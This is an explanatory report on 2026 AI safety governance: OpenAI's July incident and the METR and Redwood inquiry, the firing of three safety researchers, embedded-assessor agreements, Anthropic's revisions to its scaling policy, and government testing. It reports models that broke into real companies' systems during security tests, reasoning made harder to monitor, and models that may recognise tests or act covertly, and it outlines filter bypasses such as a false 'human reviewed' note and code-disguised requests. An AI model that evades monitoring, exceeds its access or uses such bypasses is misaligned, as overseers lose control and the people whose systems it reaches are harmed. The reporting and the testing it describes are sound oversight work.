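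OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages the same day (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had the right to remove confidential material from the METR and Redwood report. According to the investigators' opening statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they pointed out in the text, so readers could see where the company had made those cuts. The investigators concentrated on one week, 7 to 13 July, and depended on what they could find in six days.

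They had far more records than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong and overconfident. The three would have benefited from more time and from people inside OpenAI who knew which records mattered. The company had assigned Tomek Korbak, one of its safety researchers, as their main technical contact.

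METR could publish what it found but could not delay a model or order a change at OpenAI. The company had announced its pause and its new monitoring before the report came out, so the report did not cause them, although OpenAI knew throughout August that outsiders were examining the incident. The investigation did more to inform the public, which until then had detailed accounts only from the companies involved.

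### Three dismissals in October

OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October. Balesni had also worked on the company's own investigation of the July incident. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, which asked the US government to slow AI development.

The inquiry that led to the dismissals reportedly began after The Information published an article on 1 September describing the technique that made Astra's reasoning harder to read, and OpenAI suspected a leak. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal story, the security team called the three to meetings later that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to write to an outside safety researcher. A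 week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings held at the same time. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* names the outside researcher as Greenblatt, whom OpenAI had let into its offices that summer to investigate the incident.

Each of the three gave a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak wrote that the company had told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor models, according to the posts reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

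Wang said the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). She had received access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not.

On 8 October the three fired researchers published a four-page letter addressed to the board, its safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They denied being the source of the article about Astra. They wrote that they had contacted outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported, and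 that Wang had told an executive when she opened a sensitive email by accident. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reported, and agreed with the letter that models need to stay monitorable. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, without connecting this to METR or the July incident.

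The public does not know what information the three are supposed to have mishandled, who received it or which policy covered it. It also does not know what the further breach of trust was, or whether OpenAI explained it to them. OpenAI has not published evidence that any of them shared the design of Astra, and the three cannot prove that they didn't. The company generally keeps employment matters private, and employers may have good legal reasons to do so. So an observer cannot distinguish a justified dismissal from retaliation.

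Some of the facts fit both accounts. Someone leaking secrets might use disappearing messages, but so might a careful person discussing a sensitive safety problem. The three had campaigned against the kind of design that leaked, which gave them a motive to leak it and the company a motive to get rid of them. Wang's explanation, that she could open an email account because of her recruiting work, has no obvious connection with METR. The company may therefore have had different reasons for each dismissal, even though it announced them together.

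Whatever the reason, colleagues had to guess what was now allowed. The three wrote that communications about the dismissals had made other employees "afraid to speak". Their former colleagues knew that Korbak had been OpenAI's official contact with METR and that the company had dismissed him without saying publicly which conversation had gone too far.

### The contracts with outside assessors

In September, before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had just made a similar promise. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to withdraw the promise, but it went ahead, and on 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*,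 OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the chosen run and the agreed access |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with access to approved staff |
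| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

The terms were narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the assessors Transluce sends, decides on their requests for more access and may ask them to remove confidential material from the report. The assessors also may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. The July incident happened during internal testing, so they could find a similar danger and be unable to tell the public.

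Transluce did obtain some protections. It controls the wording of its report and can state publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. It will publish which access requests the company refused. It can take disputes directly to the board's safety committee, which will receive the complete findings. The committee normally learns about safety tests from the executives, so it will now have a second source of information.

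Apollo says that under its agreement it cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an explanation quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. When an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all.

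OpenAI answered that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected the assessments to become deeper. It added that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI companies closely, welcomed the agreements because he thought nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but he agreed that they did not fulfil the promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI.

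The four agreements also differ in scope. In October, METR described how an outsider could thoroughly test a developer's models for dangerous behaviour. Its agreement is less extensive than that proposal, but METR is back inside the company, focusing on the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August.

### What a tie to an outsider did for insiders

The dismissed researchers' ties to outsiders made the outsiders more effective. Six days would have been even less adequate for METR without a contact who understood the systems, and METR could then publish an analysis that an employee could not have published without permission. The employee benefited much less. Sims had written to Roosevelt, an outsider who could appoint him to a better post and keep him there, whereas METR had no authority over OpenAI's staff and could not protect Korbak's job.

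The researchers' contact with senior people at the company did not protect them either. If their letter is accurate, board members and executives knew of their outside conversations, and OpenAI dismissed the researchers anyway. Seniority had protected Sims's rank from his opponents, but OpenAI could dismiss the researchers as soon as it stopped trusting them.

In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He disputed the allegation, saying he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to Mowshowitz, he also claimed that the company had used the leak as a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. The two episodes are similar, but they cannot show how risky outside contact is. OpenAI says that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations,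 and nobody has counted how many have done so without trouble. It is also not known how often the company dismisses people for leaks unrelated to safety.

Clear rules about contact could reduce the risk. The three asked for such rules, and the November agreements provide some. An employee on the approved list now has permission to speak to an assessor. Korbak believed he had that permission but could not prove it. The company can also see from the list who is speaking to whom. An OpenAI employee who is not on the list and has a complaint about her managers can't meet Apollo in private, because Apollo has to involve the company first. Advent's reformers could meet one another privately.

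Outside scrutiny of OpenAI did not weaken after the dismissals in the way the three had feared, and the company has also put more of its staff on safety. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the documented time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and rose faster after the July incident. These are the company's own figures, and they measure how much time researchers spent on safety, not how much authority they had. They do show that OpenAI could expand its safety work while dismissing some of its most open critics.

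The assessors will still need employees who are willing to tell them where to look. Transluce has promised to publish the requests that OpenAI refuses, which will expose one way of limiting an investigation. The published refusals will not show whether employees are too afraid to tell the auditors what is really happening, as Wang said she feared after the dismissals.

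## Anthropic's rules for itself and its outside reviewers

OpenAI's leaders could break up a safety team whenever they chose. Anthropic's seven founders, who left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, tried to make safety harder to set aside. They wrote a policy that could stop them from training a model, and they gave people with no financial stake in the company the power to choose most of its board. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start.

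They also believed they could lead on safety only by building advanced models themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, calls this strategy the "race to the top". In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he argued that a company raises industry standards far more effectively when it is at the frontier. A promise to stop training works against this strategy whenever competitors keep going.

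### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and assigned safeguards to each level. A model reached the third level if, for example, it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than a search engine or a textbook did. Anthropic then had to protect the model better against theft, and could not release it if expert testers could get it to help with catastrophic misuse.

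In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures fall behind. By the end of May 2026 Anthropic had published eight versions of the policy.

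| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduced the levels, their safeguards and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Separated the thresholds for dangerous abilities from the safeguards they trigger |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added and divided thresholds for the most capable models |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the security standard for the third level |
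| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removed the promise to pause alone; added regular risk reports and outside review |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April and May 2026 | Further revisions, four versions in just over three months |

The policy affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the third level to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI delayed Astra because of the same kind of uncertainty. But eight days before the Claude release, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had relaxed what the third level required. Ryan Greenblatt, who later investigated OpenAI with METR, pointed out that Anthropic no longer had to guard against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program. Anthropic is not publicly known to have paused training under the policy in the 29 months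 that the promise lasted.

### Why Anthropic gave it up

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of using it. Semafor described the old policy as a switch that required training to stop once a model reached a threshold, unless the company could be certain that the model would be safe. A board member wrote that Anthropic wanted to respond more flexibly and stop binding itself in advance.

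Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Another reason was that tests of dangerous abilities often gave unclear results, so the company could not easily tell when a model had reached a threshold.

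Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists what the company will do on its own separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix on competitors keeps a narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic has a significant lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is under control. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether it has such a lead and can end the delay if they conclude the lead is gone.

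Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that many people had relied on the old promise when making important decisions. He called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher whom he quotes, argued that Anthropic's experiment in self-governance has largely failed if the company does not, at least while it is ahead, follow the rules it recommends for everyone. Another critic argued that if Anthropic's tests are too unclear to measure the abilities that would call for a pause, that is also a sign that self-governance is not working.

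The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. This is a better objection than the charge of a broken promise because it accepts Anthropic's description of the race. Even if each company is right that stopping alone would achieve little, they may all end up with no rule that could stop any of them.

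### Two resignations

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026, about two weeks before the new policy appeared, and published his letter to colleagues. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He added that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to act on one's values, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most.

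In his letter, Sharma did not name a model that Anthropic released too early, a rule it broke or a warning it ignored. He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society at large. Readers later connected the letter with the end of the promise to pause. Sharma may have known this was coming, but he did not mention it. The letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt the pressures that responsible-AI staff describe in interviews, but it does not show which decisions those pressures changed.

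Departing staff do not always feel free to be specific. According to the forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic once put clauses in severance agreements that stopped former employees from criticising it, and dropped them only after the public attacked OpenAI for the same practice. Nothing connects these clauses with Sharma, whose letter was friendly to his colleagues.

Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, was blunter when he resigned in September. WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that he accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded with an essay that called for the whole industry to slow down and for independent evaluators to work inside the companies. Because Coxon had left, his managers no longer had authority over him, and outsiders could discuss his claim. But Coxon did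 not get the old policy restored, and Amodei wanted competitors to slow down too.

### A trust that elects the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance investors' interests with a wider public good. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold them to this. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, who have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove directors, and the number it can choose has increased as the company has grown.

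Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar brought experience of law and international affairs. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of Cuéllar's appointment. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority.

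The company's 26 October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public made the limits of this power clearer. According to Financial Express, the seven founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The trust therefore cannot choose the remaining directors or decide on shareholders' proposals, and it does not run the company day to day. Fortune reported that the founders keep their special vote until fewer than three of them have been in their holding company for 90 days.

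The trust may not be able to protect its own powers either. Anthropic set it up so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

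Because the trust's majority gives it control of the board, Nasdaq's rules class Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempt it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a republished Reuters story, Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

The trustees are outsiders in that no executive can dismiss them. They also lose no money if the share price falls. They are closer to insiders in how they join, because the company has a say in choosing their successors, and in what they know, because people at the company run the tests and write the reports. They resemble OpenAI's safety committee, but unlike it, they can replace most of the board.

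The power to replace directors is slow and useful mainly in a serious conflict. A trustee who thinks a model is dangerous cannot stop its release by electing a director. Mowshowitz read Version 3.0 as partly addressing this by giving the board and the trust a chance to veto large advances in capability, but the company can rewrite the policy that grants the veto. The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or blocked a model, which could mean that it had no need to, that it persuaded people in private or that it would not use its power.

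### The August risk report

Version 3.0 replaced the automatic pause with regular reports in which Anthropic sets out the risks of its models and argues that they are acceptable. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that two of the report's four risk ratings had risen, though none was above "low". The risk of a model acting against its developers' intentions in a high-stakes setting rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also had to revise an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons because it discovered that one of its filters had contained a gap for eleven months.

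In its argument about misaligned models, Anthropic said that its models were unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the faults it knew about would probably do little harm, and that a severe hidden fault was very unlikely. If it was wrong about some of this, it expected its monitoring and other barriers to catch most attempts to cause a catastrophe. It said this could fail mainly if models were better at covert action than it believed, or more often recognised that they were in a test.

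The company also disclosed its own mistakes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case of agents working without monitoring or restrictions, with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a real training run, and had let the grading process in training affect models' written reasoning, which can teach them to hide their thinking. NASA's safety staff, by contrast, had not reported comparable drift to anyone who could act on it.

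Anthropic's decision that month not to pause therefore depended on whether its safeguards worked, and the company had written both the safeguards and the assessment of them.

### What METR saw and what it changed

METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's July incident, had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that AI companies give it free access to their models. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received complete drafts, the public version, and other material.

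The reviews had some effect on what Anthropic wrote. After METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a revised version in March, and METR (2026) published its reviews of both. In spring, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk from AI doing research by itself was very low. The security blogger wrote in August that the rating had stayed at "low", so Anthropic had apparently raised it from "very low" in the meantime, perhaps because of METR.

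METR saw less material for its October review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

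The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

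Jurkovic and colleagues thus agreed with Anthropic's rating while undermining its case for carrying on. A company can train a stronger model if safeguards keep the risk low and it maintains them, but if the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as they improve, and they were improving fast. Two weeks later METR published a much deeper study, based on about 11 weeks of analysing Anthropic's internal data and on interviews with the company's staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

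It came with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already passed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who had read the full study, wrote that it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed its policy's threshold for a dramatic acceleration. Readers cannot check this fully, because Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk.

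Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the safety work, answered the same day. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the omitted details would show competitors how to speed up. He promised new safety measures and a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy, but did not announce a pause.

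The most concrete result of METR's involvement was that Anthropic's own staff found a gap in an earlier search, almost by accident, while preparing files for METR. In July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. In August, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the missed records contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

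No source connects the October review with any change to a model or a safeguard. METR did expect better terms for its later work, because Anthropic had by then agreed to let evaluators work inside the company. Six days after the review, Anthropic acknowledged in its share filing that its monitoring did not cover every use of its models and might miss subtle misbehaviour, as International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reported. Companies prepare such filings over months, with lawyers who want risks disclosed, so METR may not have influenced the admission.

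### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement titled "MisAnthropic". The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They objected that it is racing its rivals towards self-improving AI while warning that people could lose control of such systems and that a few people could gain too much power from them. They also accused it of undercutting its own safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suited it. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (The National, 2026) reported that at least 80 prominent people had signed, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

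Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* names the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow among the signatories, and reports that supporters of faster AI development signed alongside people who want to slow it down. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the competing developer xAI, also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, argued that a company cannot convincingly present itself as safe while weakening its earlier commitments. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) noted that the statement is a judgement of the company's conduct and was not based on any test of its models. METR, which had tested some of the same claims, had called the present risk low.

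Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National. Amodei came closest to answering at the opening of trading the next day, when he promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. In an interview he compared AI's help with research to a car that can suddenly go 200 miles an hour when its driver is used to 60. He said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90, which is slower than it could go but still faster than before.

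The promise is also hard to reconcile with the share filing. Mowshowitz read the filing as committing Anthropic to let evaluators in but not to slow down unless the whole industry did, and as claiming that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to build better AI. Neither the statement nor the US Federal Trade Commission's demands for testimony from Anthropic's executives put investors off, and the company was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading.

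The two sides disagree about Anthropic's lobbying. The Center for AI Safety alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken bills in California and New York. A few weeks earlier, Amodei had written that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's AI safety law, than the one that passed. Both claims may be true if they concern different bills. Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode, whose complaints included a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much state law. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the federal bill better, but defended removing its promise to pause as necessary for flexibility.

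### Rules that competitors do not share

Other companies also retreated. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a general weakening of safety pledges in July. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans. The institute's co-founder Max Tegmark signed the November statement, so the institute is not a neutral judge of Anthropic, but the policy changes are public.

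Anthropic kept some of its rules even when other companies did not match them. Amodei's reply to Calvin lists several that cost it money. Its filters against biological weapons are strict enough to block legitimate biologists, and competitors advertise that theirs are looser. Anthropic had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026, but until June it let only selected partners use them, for defence against cyberattacks. Amodei thought this probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months. Anthropic also refused a US government demand to drop some restrictions on military use of its models, and was still fighting over it in court when its shares went on sale. Amodei chose these examples to make a case, and the eleven-month gap in a filter shows that a company can keep a rule and still fail to carry it out.

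The rules that lasted limit what customers may do with a model. They cost Anthropic sales, but it could still use the model for its own research. If it had paused training, it would have lost its place at the frontier, which its founders regard as the source of their influence. The promise to pause was therefore the rule under the most competitive pressure, and Anthropic removed it.

Barkett and colleagues judge a rule change by what prompted it, and by that test the removal looks more like drift than learning. Anthropic did learn that its tests were unclear, but Kaplan's explanation was about competitors. OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a company can hold back a model under its own rules while others carry on. That delay lasted only weeks, whereas Anthropic had promised to stop for as long as the safeguards took, and a company is much less likely to keep that promise alone. GovAI notes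 that California, New York and the European Union have since built laws on frameworks like Anthropic's. Amodei argued in June that governments should be able to block the release of a model, which would bind his competitors as well.

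## Outside pressure on AI developers from governments and the public

In June 2026, Amodei argued that governments should be able to block the release of a model. The United States had no safety law that allowed this, but that same month officials used export controls in a way that took offline two models made by his company, Anthropic. Most outsiders have far less power. Critics and employees can only appeal to a company, and government testers need its permission to examine a model. Attorneys general and regulators can demand documents and go to court, but most of their cases are too recent to have changed anything.

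### Google's late model card

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, but the promise was voluntary and set no deadline. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, on 25 March 2025 and described the release as experimental. It published the model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later, and the first version was only six pages.

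In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking this promise. They asked for a clear timetable for safety reports. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, but told TIME that it had given the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, access to the model only after the March release.

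When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on severe risks at about the same time. The critics had asked for this but may not have caused it. Two months earlier, California's governor had signed SB 53, a law that requires large developers to publish a report on a new model by the time they deploy it. Under the law, giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation is not deployment, so a company could still argue that an "experimental" release is exempt.

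### Employees who wrote to Washington

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes its argument at length. The signatories saw a real risk that AI's abilities would grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control the systems. They argued that society might then need more time, but that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

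The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Senior names probably made the letter safer for junior staff to sign. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list saved on the day of publication. The total later approached 1,400. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, guessed that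 this was 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading developers.

Sims had gone over the heads of superiors who defended the old gunnery, whereas the signatories of this letter had the support of many of their superiors. They were complaining about a race that no company felt able to leave on its own. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what employees can do when their managers disagree with them.

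It also got an indirect answer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, the next day, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. But President Trump resisted the idea. On 29 September, leaders of the largest companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, met him to sign an accord on "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a statement of principles in which the companies voluntarily commit to "robust internal controls".

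Five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois also replied to the employees. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the developers to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. The employees had wanted the government to organise a slowdown because companies couldn't do it alone. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so they wanted the companies to organise it.

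No company is known to have delayed a model because of the letter. OpenAI paused some of its work soon afterwards, but it attributed the pause to the Hugging Face break-in and its findings about Astra. The letter did give the industry a shared word, "pacing", which is milder than "pausing". In August Axios noted that all the leading companies were using it and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

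### Testing by invitation

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models with the developers' consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had made similar agreements by June 2026.

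The Trump administration had abolished security reviews of AI that it considered too burdensome. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it began to reconsider after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for public release because the model was so good at finding software flaws. The company's own warning led the government to look more closely at the whole industry.

The testers' findings have led to changes in safeguards. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had given both institutes early versions of the filters that stop its models from helping with dangerous weapons. The testers found that a false note saying a human had already reviewed the material could get a request past the filters, and Anthropic fixed this. They also built a more sophisticated attack that disguised harmful exchanges in code. Anthropic said it redesigned the safeguard in response, because patching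 only that attack would have left similar ones possible.

OpenAI gave a comparable account in the same month. The British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI had changed some of its filters as a result. CAISI found that an attacker could take control of the computer ChatGPT Agent was using by combining two security flaws in the product with a trick that hijacked the model. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but by then the product was already on sale.

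These are the clearest documented cases of outsiders improving an AI developer's safeguards. Both sides wanted the same thing, since a company gains nothing from a filter that strangers can get round, and such a fix takes little time. But the examples come from the companies, which had agreed to the tests and chose what to publish. If a company rejected an institute's advice, the public might never learn of it.

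The institutes also cannot make a developer delay a release. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-5 system card that the British testers had found one attack that got through every layer of protection, and that the company was still patching it. The same institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers grant access to non-public material through individual contracts, whose terms outsiders rarely see, and can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published.

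### A voluntary review and a compulsory shutdown

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that expanded voluntary testing of AI models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs federal agencies to design a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order states that this section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, Trump had withdrawn an earlier draft in May, partly because its review period was longer.

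The agencies finished the framework in August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* describes tests of hacking ability only. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* pointed out that the administration did not disclose the thresholds, the testing methods or how it would report results. It was also unclear what would happen if a model did badly. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the document was still unpublished. No model is publicly known to have changed because of this review, but with so little published, outsiders might not hear of it if one had.

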